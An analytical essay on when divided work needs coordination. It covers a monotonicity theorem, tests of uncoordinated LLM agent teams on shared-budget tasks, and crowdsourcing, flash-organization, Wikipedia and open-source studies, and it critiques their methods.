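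The same distinction applies to a sequence with feedback. The work stays monotonic if the designer sends a page back suggesting an extra caption, but not if the designer sends it back for cuts. Some corrections also retract nothing. A writer who changes "allow at least an hour" to "allow at least 90 minutes" hasn't contradicted the first statement, since a walk that takes at least 90 minutes also takes at least an hour.

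This improves on Thompson's scale in one respect. Thompson prescribed mutual adjustment for all reciprocal work, but the two storytellers could simply read each other's additions and continue the story.

The proofs are short because the definitions already assume most of the conclusion. Ju counts a job as pooled only if each part is monotonic and the outputs combine without conflict. A job is sequential only if adding to a step's input never makes that step retract any of its output. It follows that the whole job never retracts anything either. The argument is valid, but it leaves open how many real jobs meet the definitions.

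### The price of coordinating everything

Ju also calculates what an organization would waste by coordinating every task equally. Suppose it has *n* tasks, a fraction *f* of which are non-monotonic. Each task costs 1 without coordination and *c* with it.

- Coordinating everything costs *nc*.
- Coordinating only the non-monotonic tasks costs *n*(1 − *f*) + *nfc*.
- The difference is *n*(1 − *f*)(*c* − 1).

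Dividing the difference by *nc* gives the avoidable share of the bill:

T = (1 − f)(c − 1) / c

Ju classed 17 of 65 business workflows as non-monotonic, so *f* is about 0.26. In the simulations described below, coordination multiplied the cost by 2.3 to 4.4. Take the cost of one uncoordinated workflow as 1. If *c* = 2.3, the total cost is 149.5 when all 65 workflows are coordinated and 87.1 when only the 17 are, so T is about 42%. If *c* = 4.4, T is about 57%.

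T is a share of total spending, which includes the work itself, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of coordination spending. The avoidable share of coordination spending is larger. Coordinating all the tasks adds *n*(*c* − 1) to the cost, and 1 − *f* of that, or 74%, is avoidable whatever *c* is.

As Ju acknowledges, both figures are upper bounds, because they assume an organization that treats every task the same way. The town never planned meetings about the listings, so it can't save money by cancelling those meetings.

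### Counting monotonic work

The 65 workflows come from a standard list of business processes kept by the American Productivity & Quality Center, and each involves a team of two to five. Ju classed 48 of them (74%) as monotonic, including nine that need the right order. All four workflows in risk and compliance were monotonic, since they mostly consist of separate reports, but only four of the seven in finance were.

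For a wider sample, Ju had GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, label 13,417 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The model classed 5,564 tasks (about 42%) as monotonic, with rates of 52% in the sciences and 32% in management. Using the overall rate lowers T to between 23% and 32%.

The second count isn't independent of the first. Ju chose the model and its instructions after checking that it could reproduce Ju's own labels for the 65 workflows, which it did at least 95% of the time. That agreement doesn't show that Ju's labels were right. The O*NET tasks also describe what one person does, so the model had to label them as if a team were dividing them.

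How someone describes a task can change its class. Ju described ten of the 65 workflows again, each in another reasonable way, and three changed class. A product review became non-monotonic once later reviewers could reject earlier specifications. Dividing an investment budget among divisions became monotonic when each had a fixed amount from the start, and so did assigning technicians to jobs when each region had its own technicians. Counting every borderline workflow as non-monotonic would lower the monotonic share from 74% to 60%.

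Two of the three changes set fixed shares, as the guidebook's eight-page rule does. Somebody still has to choose the shares, but they do so before the work starts, so nobody has to wait for the decision.

### Zero out of 120

Ju then gave ten tasks to small teams of AI agents, using GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the coordinated version, an orchestrator agent planned the work, assigned it to the other agents, settled conflicts and combined the results. In the uncoordinated version, each agent got only the description of its own part, and a program joined the outputs. Each model did each task ten times.

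| Type of task | Workflows out of 65 | Example | Success of uncoordinated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic | 39 | Auditing different kinds of compliance | 90–100% |
| Monotonic in the right order | 9 | Passing a support ticket to more senior staff | 60–100% |
| Non-monotonic | 17 | Dividing a budget | 0% |

The four non-monotonic tasks were dividing $50 million among five divisions, dividing 25 new jobs among five departments, choosing features for a software team with limited time, and scheduling four products on two production lines. Uncoordinated agents broke the limit in all 120 runs. The orchestrator eliminated most of these violations.

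The low scores in the middle row came from the two Claude models, which succeeded 60% and 70% of the time on the support ticket. Ju attributes this to differences in the models' ability. That explanation is odd because GPT-4.1 mini, generally a weaker model than Sonnet 4.5, scored 100%.

The theorem doesn't predict the zeros, so they support it less strongly than they appear to. The theorem is that agents who don't coordinate can't be *sure* of staying within a shared limit. Whether they exceed it depends on how much they request. If each of the five departments had requested five people, they would have met the limit of 25 every time without communicating. The agents failed because each one requested what its own department could use, without seeing the others' requests, and nobody trimmed the total. Five people making requests in the same way would probably have failed too.

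The number of runs also makes the result look stronger than it is. Ju set the models to choose the most likely next word each time, so ten attempts at the same task tend to produce similar results. The 120 failures are closer to 12 independent observations, one for each model on each task.

Some of the uncoordinated agents also had more help than others. In the sequential tasks, each agent still received the previous agent's output, because Ju counts the handoff as part of the task. Thompson would have called that handoff a plan. The budget agents got no equivalent, such as a rule that no division may ask for more than $10 million. Agents that followed such a rule would have stayed within the limit, and Ju treats a task with this kind of rule as monotonic when reclassifying the investment budget.

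Theoretical work on the theorem supports this. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) shows that machines can do some seemingly non-monotonic work without coordinating if they have enough information to conclude that a fact doesn't exist. They can do more of this work when each machine has more information. For example, if the listing writers know that only the harbour district allows Sunday trading, a harbour writer who finds nothing open there on Sunday can report that nothing is open in any district without calling the others. The simulations compared agents that knew almost nothing about each other with agents that had an orchestrator, but didn't test any cases in between.

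### Is a shared budget pooled work?

All 17 non-monotonic workflows involve sharing a finite resource, such as money, staff or machine time. Ju labels them reciprocal, but Thompson defined his types by the flow of work, and five divisions that draw on one budget don't pass any work to each other.

Earlier writers disagree about where such cases belong. Malone and Crowston describe Thompson's pooled type as activities that "share or produce common resources but are otherwise independent", and the five divisions fit that description. Victor and Blackburn read pooled units as using "independent inputs", which would rule out a common budget. Ju's definition rules it out too, because requests that add up to more than the budget can't be combined without conflict.

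If Malone and Crowston are right, the 17 workflows are pooled, so some pooled work isn't monotonic and the first part of Ju's result fails. The result holds under Ju's definition, but only because that definition puts the difficult cases in another type. Ju didn't list any of the 17 for having parts that keep reshaping one another, as the walks and the map do. The survey therefore provides very little evidence about the kind of work that Thompson thought required mutual adjustment.

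Thompson's advice fits the theorem better than his types do. He recommended standardization for pooled work, and giving each division a standard share makes the budget monotonic, as the word count does for the listings.

Monotonicity is useful for judging whether anything one worker does can make another's finished work wrong, a question Thompson's types leave vague. Asking it about each pair of jobs is easier than deciding which type the whole project belongs to.

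### Correct, but not necessarily good

The theorem covers only whether the result meets its specification. Ju notes that sections written separately may be valid but slow to produce, repetitive or inconsistent in style. The simulations also set a low bar for quality. A plan that gave each of the five divisions one dollar would have passed the budget test, because it included them all and stayed under $50 million.

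A choice that looks stylistic is sometimes governed by an unstated requirement. If one listing puts the bakery on "Market Square" and another puts the fish restaurant on "the Old Market", each is correct by itself, but a visitor may look for two squares. Once the town decides that every place must have one name, one writer's choice of name can make another's listing wrong, and the work is no longer monotonic. Ju considers such hidden constraints the most dangerous source of error, because wrongly calling a task monotonic can spoil the result, while the opposite mistake mainly wastes money.

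An organization can also avoid coordination by accepting some errors, so coordination is unavoidable only when the result must be right the first time. Hellerstein and Alvaro give the example of an online shop that takes orders without checking its stock across every system. It occasionally sells something it doesn't have, and then sends the customer an apology and a coupon.

Even when work needs coordination, a manager doesn't have to provide it. In Hellerstein's version of the theory, non-monotonic work requires commitments, decisions that permanently rule out some possibilities, as closing the polls does. Computers usually enforce them with a lock or a procedure for reaching agreement among equals. The guidebook's writers could likewise vote on the map's scale and agree not to reopen the question. A central coordinator makes consistency simpler, as *Language Model Teams as Distributed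 Systems* (2026) points out, but it can become a bottleneck, and everything stops if it fails. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a planning experiment in which a notebook shared by AI agents helped more than their orchestrator did. Ju's simulations had no shared notebook, so they can't show whether the agents needed an orchestrator or just a way to see one another's requests.

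## Why small context-free tasks failed on complex projects

Ju's budget agents overspent because none of them could see what the others were requesting. Crowd workers usually know just as little about each other. From about 2010, researchers nevertheless tried to have crowds produce articles, software and even a scientific paper, with mixed results.

Suppose the town posts its guidebook on Mechanical Turk as 500 five-minute jobs and gets back a mess. The walks and the map may constrain each other too much to be divided among separate people. The town may have worked out what kind of book it wanted only after seeing the first drafts, so it couldn't have written the right instructions beforehand. The workers may have lacked context, and sent readers down a lane without knowing that the next walk used it too. Or the town may have offered a few cents a job and got careless work from people who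 can't write.

There are four possible explanations: coupling, unspecified goals, missing context, and unskilled or badly paid workers. The town could address a lack of skill by hiring better writers for the same 500 jobs, and a lack of context by showing every worker the whole book. But neither remedy helps much if the town keeps changing its mind, and good writers who can see the whole book may still make conflicting changes to their walks at the same time.

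### An article for three dollars

In 2011, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a system called CrowdForge to get complex work done on Mechanical Turk. They modelled it on MapReduce, a method for spreading a computation over many machines. A partition task splits the job, map tasks complete the pieces, and reduce tasks merge the results.

For an encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline with headings such as "History". The software used this outline to create the later jobs, so the researchers didn't have to choose the headings. For each heading, several workers found one fact each, and another worker turned those facts into a paragraph. The software then put the paragraphs one after another.

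They made five articles this way. On average, an article took 36 jobs, cost $3.26 and was 658 words long. For comparison, eight workers each wrote a whole article alone for $3.05, and these articles averaged 393 words. Fifteen other workers rated each article on its facts, language and structure, and on how much they liked it. The group articles averaged 4.01 out of 5 and the individual ones 3.75, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The entry in the Simple English Wikipedia scored 3.95.

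These results make it harder to blame the workers. People paid about nine cents a job, each writing no more than a small part, together produced an article roughly as good as a Wikipedia entry. It was also better than articles written by one person, although a lone writer paid $3.05 had good reason to stop early. In another trial, workers produced a table comparing family cars in 54 jobs, for $3.70. The researchers couldn't get anyone to make a similar table alone, even for more money than the whole group received.

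However, the paragraphs in each article didn't depend much on one another. The researchers described article writing as interdependent, but they joined the finished paragraphs without further editing because they considered them "relatively independent". A paragraph about the subway stays correct whatever the history paragraph contains. But every paragraph depended on the outline, and one bad outline spoiled the later steps of an article. In a separate test, the researchers partly remedied this problem by having workers combine the best elements of three outlines. Other workers preferred the combined outlines to the originals 61% of the time.

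The researchers then had workers turn a scientific paper about popularity in an artificial music market into a newspaper story, a task the researchers thought might fail. Two professional journalists helped them list the parts of such a story. The researchers first gave workers the whole paper and asked for its most important finding, but this was too much work for one task. Workers did better with just the abstract and an example of a good opening from another story. The final workflow had 31 subtasks and used 262 contributions, which cost about $100 in total.

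Expert raters gave the openings between 1.25 and 6.25 out of 7. The descriptions of the research did worse, with a top score of 4.4. None of the openings or descriptions mentioned an important finding, that nobody could reliably predict which songs would become popular. The scientist who wrote the paper remarked that many real reporters had missed it too, so missing context may not explain the omission.

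### Letting the crowd plan

CrowdForge's workers could choose the headings but not the steps. Turkomatic, which Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann developed in 2011 and 2012, left more of the planning to workers. A worker who received a large job could do it or split it into smaller jobs for others. The person who requested the work could leave the crowd alone or step in to change the plan, edit the results or ask for new ones.

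Crowds that planned without supervision were only partly successful. Quality improved substantially when requesters stepped in.

A requester who does this is acting as a manager, but is also the only person who knows what the work is for. So the improvement could have come from having someone in charge, having someone who could see the whole plan, or workers learning what the requester wanted. Valentine and colleagues stress context in their review of crowdsourcing, writing that workers who have to plan for themselves don't always know enough to do it well and may make inconsistent or illogical changes.

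### Experts with a fixed plan

If unskilled workers are the main obstacle, hiring experts should remove it. For *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues hired designers, usability researchers and programmers through oDesk, an online marketplace for freelancers, and linked their tasks in a workflow. One expert turned a rough sketch into a mockup, a second listed its usability problems, and the first revised it. A programmer then built a working prototype, a researcher tested it on users, and the programmer fixed the problems the users had. Software notified people when the work they needed was ready and updated the timetable if someone ran late.

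In an experiment, the researchers randomly divided 22 freelancers into six teams and asked each team for a simple party-planning app based on a sketch. Three teams followed the workflow. The other three had the same chat and shared folder but planned the work themselves.

| Team | Hours worked by all members | Hours from start to finish | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 11:02 | 17:16 | $211.78 |
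| Workflow | 13:52 | 24:10 | $364.80 |
| Workflow | 14:13 | 23:51 | $215.58 |
| Self-managed | 14:30 | 37:03 | $322.22 |
| Self-managed | 29:20 | 12:24 | $612.79 |
| Self-managed | 27:30 | 37:01 | $430.59 |

All six apps were good enough, but the workflow teams needed about 13 hours of work on average and the self-managed teams nearly 24. Even the slowest workflow team took 17 minutes less than the fastest self-managed one. Chance alone would put the three quickest teams in the workflow group one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three teams from six. With so few teams, this test can't give a stronger result.

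The self-managed teams wasted effort in several ways. Some combined steps that should have been separate or did them in the wrong order, for example by testing the rough mockup on users but never the prototype. People also invented work while they waited for a colleague. One team didn't coordinate at all, and its members found the project extremely frustrating. Another worked together constantly, as if in one room, and produced a high-quality app at great expense. It was probably the team that had the largest bill and finished in 12 hours and 24 minutes, sooner than any workflow team.

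So a fixed plan can coordinate experts whose work is at least moderately interdependent. This fits Thompson's account, because the workflow had turned most of the job into a sequence, with set places for revisions after the usability review and the user test.

But the workflow teams did have some management. The researchers had worked out their sequence of tasks, based on a standard design method. Each task had one person who was responsible for it and took on a temporary management role, and the requester could answer questions, pause the project and change the plan. In a separate project, a director oversaw an animated film from start to finish and replaced the illustrator after an argument. The experiment had no teams led by project managers, and Retelny and colleagues thought future studies should make that comparison.

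### When the plan stopped fitting

Several of the same researchers later tried this approach on more open-ended apps and games, but the pilots "kept failing". Valentine and colleagues concluded that flash teams still worked like an assembly line, with tasks, roles and dependencies that stayed the same from beginning to end, and turned to hierarchies instead.

The pilots and the party-planning app both had expert teams, so the more obvious difference is the goal. Before anyone builds a task list, a designer can picture how people will add, edit and complete tasks. A new game is much harder to picture, and it is hard to know which parts will be boring until somebody plays it. But a larger, more original product probably also has more parts that constrain each other, so the pilots don't show whether the workflows failed because nobody knew the goal well enough or because the parts depended too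 much on each other.

Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied 22 workers following workflows in six web-development teams. The workflows helped them coordinate, but often stopped them from changing the plan when it no longer suited the project.

According to *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), 1cademy's class notes on the study, workers sometimes saw a better solution but couldn't carry it out within the workflow's strict constraints. Because each person could complete a step alone, the workflow also encouraged people to think about their own step rather than the finished product. In the guidebook example, a designer assigned only to lay out page 42 might realize that the walks would work better as separate folding maps but have no way to make that change.

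The notes contrast these workers with "role-based teams", whose members could talk to each other and change course together. The study's size also matches the 2014 experiment, which had 22 workers in six teams. If these are the same teams, the study compared following a workflow with self-management, and again no team had a manager. In that case, the self-managed teams were free to adapt but worked almost twice as many hours.

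The researchers didn't recommend abandoning structure. 1cademy's *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)* (2021) reports that they wanted future systems to balance it with flexibility. 1cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists some changes that existing platforms could make:

- give workers a panic button to press when the design of a task needs to change;
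- let people later in the workflow inspect earlier work and send it back;
- explain the workflow and its assumptions, so that workers understand how their decisions affect others;
- hire project managers to watch the workflow and respond to the panic button and requests for revisions.

Only the last of these adds a manager. Sending work back lets people correct a mistake without a manager, and explaining the workflow gives workers the context they were missing. A panic button is less useful alone, because someone still has to decide what to do when a worker presses it.

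*Crowdsourcing Team Formation With Worker-Centered Modeling* cites the study as evidence for a broader claim, that purely top-down solutions stifle initiative and keep workers from adapting their approach to the task. That may be true when nobody can change the plan, but a manager who listens to the designer's idea about folding maps can change it.

### From classifying galaxies to writing a paper

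In *Coordinating Advanced Crowd Work*, Crowston, Mitchell and Østerlund studied volunteers who moved from simple tasks to complicated ones. In the Galaxy Zoo project, volunteers look at photographs of galaxies and answer questions about their shapes, such as how many spiral arms they can see. The software gives each picture to several people and takes the most common answer. Assigning the work is easy too, because any volunteer can have the next picture they haven't already seen.

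A later project, Galaxy Zoo Quench, invited volunteers to interpret the data and write an academic paper with the scientists. The organizers had reason to be optimistic because volunteers had already discovered a new kind of astronomical object, and some had analyzed the data on their own initiative.

Crowston and colleagues explain why the paper needed far more coordination. The research problem in the introduction has to fit the literature review, and the analysis has to solve it. If two people disagree about the number of spiral arms, the software can count votes, but if they write two versions of the same argument, somebody has to choose one or merge them. A volunteer may also promise a section and never deliver it. Only a few writing tasks, such as proofreading, don't affect the rest of the paper.

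The project ran into difficulties. Its discussion board had threads about errors in the classification results and problems with the choice of galaxies. The board also had an announcement of a temporary pause and a proposal for "reviving and completing" the project.

Low pay is a poor explanation for this failure, because the volunteers who successfully classified galaxies weren't paid. Coupling between tasks is a better explanation, but skill also matters, since scientists spend years learning what their field expects of data and papers, and classifying galaxies doesn't require that training. Writing a paper is also more open-ended, because nobody can plan every section before analyzing the data. The change from classifying galaxies to writing papers altered coupling, skill and open-endedness at once.

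People may still need to talk to each other when writing is divided into small tasks. Crowston and colleagues mention that users of another system, which split paper writing into microtasks, interacted a good deal despite its design.

### Small pieces that did fit together

Two other projects suggest that missing context was not the only cause of failure. In the 2016 Knowledge Accelerator system, crowd workers gathered information from the web, organized it and turned it into articles. The articles were coherent even though no worker saw the whole. The software gave each worker the pieces needed for one step, so the system as a whole held information that no single worker had.

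Microtask programming gives a developer one small part of a program, such as a function to calculate the price of an order. The developer adds or tests one behaviour, perhaps in 15 minutes, and then somebody else continues. The instructions contain everything the developer needs to know about the function, so nobody has to understand the rest of the program first.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza tested this with 28 developers, who worked on a small online-shopping service for four hours. Half worked alone in the usual way, and the other half worked on microtasks in crowds of seven.

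The microtask developers made their first contribution after an average of 44 minutes, compared with 164 for the others. A crowd of seven completed 5.76 times as much work as one developer, about 82% of the ideal sevenfold increase. On a separate measure, output per hour, individual microtask developers were less productive by a factor of 1.3. Four reviewers who didn't know how the code had been written found no significant difference in quality.

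This randomized experiment, in which both groups worked on the same program, is the best evidence here that small tasks can work for software. But there were only two crowds of seven people, so the result may depend on who happened to work together, and the code from two crowds is too small a sample to rule out a modest difference in quality. The program was also small, and the experiment didn't cover maintenance, when developers have to change code that other code already relies on.

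### Who did the design?

Someone had already decided what the functions in the shopping service should do, and Aghayi and LaToza say they didn't study the effort of preparing that design. In microtask programming, a client defines the program's endpoints, the places where other programs send it requests, and the types of data it uses. These decisions settle much of what the parts must share. If one function returns a price in cents and another expects dollars, each can be correct by itself and the customer still pays the wrong amount. Once the client has defined a price as a number of cents, the developers writing the two functions don't need to discuss it.

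Other systems leave similar decisions to one person. Aghayi and LaToza list six that use microtasks in software work:

| System | What the crowd does | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd Microservices | Builds a small service | Defines endpoints and data types |
| CrowdCode | Builds a library of functions | Specifies the main functions and data types |
| Apparition | Builds a prototype interface | Sketches and describes it while the crowd works |
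| CrowdDesign | Designs parts of a web app | Assembles the parts |
| CodeOn | Helps a programmer | Asks for help aloud |
| Mercury | Explores and reviews code | Nothing |

In five of the six systems, somebody outside the crowd specifies the work or puts it together. The exception is Mercury, which has no separate client because it helps one programmer continue their own work on a phone. Apparition gives its workers the whole design, so it is a poor example of work without context.

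The CrowdForge researchers and two journalists designed the science story's workflow and revised it each time a step failed. The designers of the Knowledge Accelerator decided how workers would turn scattered web pages into an article. Like the ImageNet researchers, both groups did most of a manager's job before the workers started.

Designing such a workflow is worthwhile when people can reuse it many times. Articles about New York and London contain different facts, but both need an outline, research and written paragraphs. An unusual app may need a new workflow, and by the time its designers have worked out how every part should fit, they may have done much of the difficult work.

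### Coupling or specification?

Low skill and low pay are the weakest explanations for these failures. They probably contributed to some of the weaker news openings, and writing a scientific paper requires scientific knowledge. But low-paid workers produced decent encyclopedia articles, and experts failed in pilots with fixed plans.

Missing context explains more, but workers don't always need all the context. The programmers needed to know what their function should do, and had little use for the shop's history. Problems arise when the designer doesn't think to pass on something that affects a worker's choice. This happens more often when parts depend on each other, and even more often when the plan is likely to change.

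That leaves coupling and unspecified goals as the stronger explanations, and none of these studies varied them separately. A researcher could do so by comparing four guidebook projects. In the first, workers write restaurant listings from a fixed template. In the second, the listings are still independent, but the town keeps changing what they should contain. In the third, workers produce the walks and their shared map, with every route decided beforehand. In the fourth, they do the same work, but the town chooses routes as the drafts come in. All four projects would need the same workers, pay and access to information.

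If microtasks worked for the walks with fixed routes but failed for both changing projects, coupling would matter mainly when nobody can plan for it. Galbraith's theory suggests something like this, and the 2014 flash teams offer a little support, since a workflow coordinated their mockup, prototype and user tests even though these all affected each other. If microtasks failed even with fixed routes, workers would need to adjust some parts to fit each other during the work, however clearly the town had described the book.

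## Whether the missing coordination has to come from a hierarchy

After their fixed workflows failed, Valentine and colleagues put the freelancers under leaders in what they called a flash organization, a temporary company of online freelancers with teams and a chart of who answers to whom. Three of these each finished a product within six weeks. Their success is evidence for hierarchy, but volunteers have written an encyclopedia and a great deal of software with much less formal authority.

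### How a flash organization works

Freelancers who have just met lack the common ground that colleagues build over years. Valentine and colleagues borrowed a remedy from film crews and disaster response teams, whose members may also be strangers. A boom operator, who holds the microphone, knows what the camera crew does on any film set, so they can work together on the first day.

Each position in a flash organization is likewise a role, such as interface designer, that any qualified person can fill. Roles belong to teams, a team may have a lead, and an overall leader can make any decision or delegate it. When a worker submits a finished task, the person one level up accepts it or returns it with comments.

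Foundry, a web platform, stored this structure and hired people to fill its roles. Freelancers first completed a test task of one to three hours. When a leader added a role, Foundry emailed everyone who had passed the relevant test, and the first to respond had ten minutes to accept. Filling a role this way took a median of about 14 minutes, compared with 15 hours when leaders chose candidates themselves.

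The researchers also wanted workers to be able to change the plan. If everybody could edit one shared chart, people might keep undoing each other's changes. If only the leader could edit it, good ideas from lower down might be lost. They settled on a procedure that programmers use for code. The guidebook's designer, who thinks the walks would work better as folding maps, could use it like this:

1. The designer makes a copy, or branch, of the current organization, with all its roles, teams and tasks.
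2. In the copy, the designer adds a print specialist and replaces the page-layout tasks. Foundry highlights the differences from the original.
3. The designer brings in any changes that others have made in the meantime and sends a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the copy into the original.
4. Everyone can discuss the request in a shared chat channel, but the person one level up decides.
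5. If the answer is yes, Foundry merges the changes, notifies people and hires the print specialist. If the designer has edited a task that somebody else deleted, the reviewer resolves the conflict.

### Three products in six weeks

The leaders came from outside the research team. A medical student wanted the ambulance app, a group of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a web portal for planning client workshops. The researchers helped them use Foundry but made no organizational decisions for them.

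In total, 93 workers in 24 teams spent 3,261 hours on 639 tasks. Three outside experts judged whether each product met its goal and was at least average for its kind, and all three products passed. That is a modest standard. The teams also cut back their plans for the portal when its leader risked missing the budget and the deadline, which may have been sensible but made the goal easier to reach.

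The card game shows how leaders can add coordination when the need for it appears late. Each card has a prompt for telling a true story, such as "Fake It Till You Make It", and a short poem. The leaders hired 12 poets, who could all write at once because no poem depended on another. When the leaders read the poems, they realized that they wanted one tone throughout. That made the finished poems interdependent, since a joke on one card could now clash with a solemn verse on the next. So the leaders created the role of "Chief Poetry Officer" and hired another poet to review the poems and make them consistent.

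The leaders acted as managers here because they noticed the problem and changed the division of labour. The new poet was an integrator with the power to revise. Since one person now handled every poem, this part of the job was also close to undivided. Once the leaders knew what tone they wanted, it might also have worked to describe it on a page and ask the 12 poets to revise their own verses.

### Who changed the plan

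The three organizations made 566 changes to their own structure. Multiplying out the percentages that the paper gives for each project produces these numbers:

| Project | Cost | Changes | Proposed by leaders | Proposed by team leads | Proposed by workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance app | $46,191 | 335 | 24 | 311 | 0 |
| Card game | $6,650 | 113 | 24 | 54 | 35 |
| Workshop portal | $36,604 | 118 | 79 | 21 | 18 |
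| Total | $89,445 | 566 | 127 | 386 | 53 |

On these figures, leaders proposed 22.4% of the changes, team leads 68.2% and workers 9.4%. The paper's text swaps the leaders' and workers' shares, probably by mistake. This makes the organizations look more bottom-up than they were. The zero for the ambulance app is also odd, since the paper describes a marketing worker on that project who created four pull requests to replace a web page. Perhaps the paper counted that person as a team lead.

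The person who filed a request wasn't always the one who thought of it. After users said the ambulance app had to handle severe injuries, the student sketched a new design and the team leads turned the sketches into requests for new tasks. The count also gives extending a deadline the same weight as adding a whole team.

Workers mostly bypassed the procedure for small repairs. They saw little point in updating the task list for every bug, so they claimed and fixed bugs among themselves in real time. Even in the best case for hierarchy, then, workers coordinated some of the work by mutual adjustment. Some workers also thought their leaders changed the plan too readily and should have planned more carefully.

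### What the hierarchy may have contributed

Valentine and colleagues describe their result as an "existence claim". They set out to show that a flash organization can complete such projects, and they didn't compare it with any other structure. They acknowledge that a randomized experiment would isolate causes better.

The successful projects differed from the failed pilots in at least three ways. They added a hierarchy, let people revise the plan, and hired workers throughout the project instead of all at the start. Any of these changes could explain the success, and a group can revise its plan without a hierarchy.

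Leaders also kept rehiring the same people for new tasks. In Stanford HAI's *Flash Teams* (2025), Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, recalls that the same people often stayed as their roles changed quickly. By the later weeks, some of the coordination may have come from what workers had learned about each other. Valentine still sees a place for a project manager, comparing the role to that of a general contractor on a house.

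Supervisors may have been useful for measuring and checking work as well as for coordinating it. Alkhatib, Bernstein and Levi argue in *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through The Historical Lens of Piecework* that employers could pay by the piece only where output was easy to measure. In the 19th century, the astronomer George Airy could mail calculations to young men with little mathematical training, because two of them did each calculation and a third person compared the answers. The Santa Fe Railway used piecework for more skilled jobs, and needed clerks, inspectors and efficiency experts to run the system.

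No such comparison works for a poem, so somebody has to read and judge it, even if it is the only poem in the game. Somebody reviewed every finished task in a flash organization, so the hierarchy may have helped by catching poor work as well as by making the parts fit together.

### Many editors, one article

Valentine and colleagues contrast their design with peer production, in which volunteers choose their own tasks and nobody directs the whole. They argue that peer production suits loosely coupled work but has trouble integrating separate parts. Wikipedia is a good test of this because its articles involve both kinds of work. An editor can add a singer's date of birth without reading the rest of the article, but merging two sections requires considering most of it.

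In 2008, Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut found that extra editors helped an article only if the editors coordinated suitably. Explicit discussion improved articles with relatively few editors but harmed those with many. A large crowd, like the seven potters in Mintzberg's studio, probably has too many pairs of people to keep in touch. Having a small core of editors do most of the work was effective even with a large crowd.

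That study measured only the overall quality of each article. A year later, in *Coordination in Collective Intelligence*, Kittur, Lee and Kraut separated the types of task. They first measured the coverage and readability of 20 articles about American rock singers. Editors can improve coverage independently, but readability depends on how the whole text fits together.

Articles with more editors had better coverage on an automatic count of words, links, references and similar items, but a check for ten specific facts showed no clear gain. They also tended to be less readable, though this result was borderline statistically significant. A concentrated core of editors didn't improve readability by itself, but it reduced the loss of readability associated with having many editors.

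The second test used 230 articles that experienced Wikipedians had reviewed. The researchers sorted the reviewers' suggestions into independent problems, such as a missing citation, and interdependent ones, such as sections in a confusing order. They then estimated how the interdependent share changed each time the number of editors doubled:

change in share = 0.016 − 0.127 × (G − average G)

G is the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally the editors divided the work. It is 0 if they all made the same number of edits and approaches 1 if one person made nearly all of them. When G is average, each doubling of the number of editors adds 1.6 percentage points, so going from 16 editors to 256 adds 6.4 points. When G is about 0.13 above average, the two terms cancel and extra editors make no difference.

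The share of problems that are interdependent can rise even if their number doesn't. If a crowd supplies all the missing citations, for example, most of the remaining problems will be interdependent. Kittur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from a real increase in interdependent problems. Nearly half of the problems they classed as interdependent concerned conventions, such as date formats, which a style rule can settle without a core group.

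A core group isn't a hierarchy in the usual sense, because its members can't assign work to anybody. Kittur and colleagues suspect it helps by giving an article a structure that other people can fill in. That would explain why concentrating the work mattered mainly when there were many editors, but the researchers didn't observe what the core editors did. If they are right, the core does part of a manager's job without a manager's authority. It also leaves the most tightly coupled editing to a few people, which partly avoids dividing it.

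They proposed going further with a temporary "article guide" who could lock parts of a page during a major restructuring. The guide would be closer to a manager, though they worried that formal control might drive volunteers away.

### Coordinating through the program

*The Mirroring Hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether the ties between people match the dependencies in what they are making. The ties include talking to each other, working in the same place and having the same employer. Of the descriptive studies of industries and firms, 70% found strong evidence of a match and 8% found none. Of the descriptive studies of open collaborative projects, most of which produced software, 56% did not support the hypothesis. Many open-source programmers apparently work on connected code without the ties a firm would give them.

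They can do this partly because everyone can see the program and test a change quickly. In some programming contests, entrants may copy and alter each other's code. One observer called a winning entry the "tangled effort of dozens of people", although those people were competing. Neither a manager nor anyone else divided the program among them, since each entrant could change any part of it.

Colfer and Baldwin also describe stigmergy, in which people coordinate through the changing product, much as ants follow trails other ants have left. A programmer looks at the program, makes a change and sees what happens. If the change does damage, somebody can restore the earlier version. The guidebook's shared map works similarly.

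According to Colfer and Baldwin, however, stigmergy works only if people can choose well without exchanging information, so it doesn't suit work with epistemic interdependence. The more complex parts of an open-source program tend to attract a core group, whose members work across the whole system and talk to each other often. In Linux, Torvalds was part of this core and decided what went into each release. So these projects get by with less hierarchy than a firm, but they don't clearly show that tightly coupled work can do without anyone at the centre.

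### Interfaces in place of managers

Some theorists think good design can make much of this coordination unnecessary by dividing a product into modules that have many dependencies inside them and few between them. Each module's interface specifies what the other modules can rely on. In 1972, the computer scientist David Parnas argued that each module should hide a design decision from the rest. If the other modules don't rely on that decision, its owner can change it without disrupting other people's work.

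In the guidebook, the interface could require every walk to have its own map, fill eight pages, and start and end at a named bus stop. The writer of the harbour walk can then add the lighthouse or reverse the route, and nobody else has to change anything.

Open-source software offers some support for this view. Four studies in Colfer and Baldwin's review found it more modular than proprietary software. Open-source programs tended to have a smaller central core, so a change in one place was less likely to affect other parts.

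But somebody has to find the right interface first. MacDuffie (2013) points to studies in which modules emerged only after people had communicated and coordinated intensively. On this view, close joint work often produces the clear boundaries between modules that later let people work apart. Whoever wrote the guidebook's bus-stop rule, for example, had to know how visitors arrive and where the routes could start.

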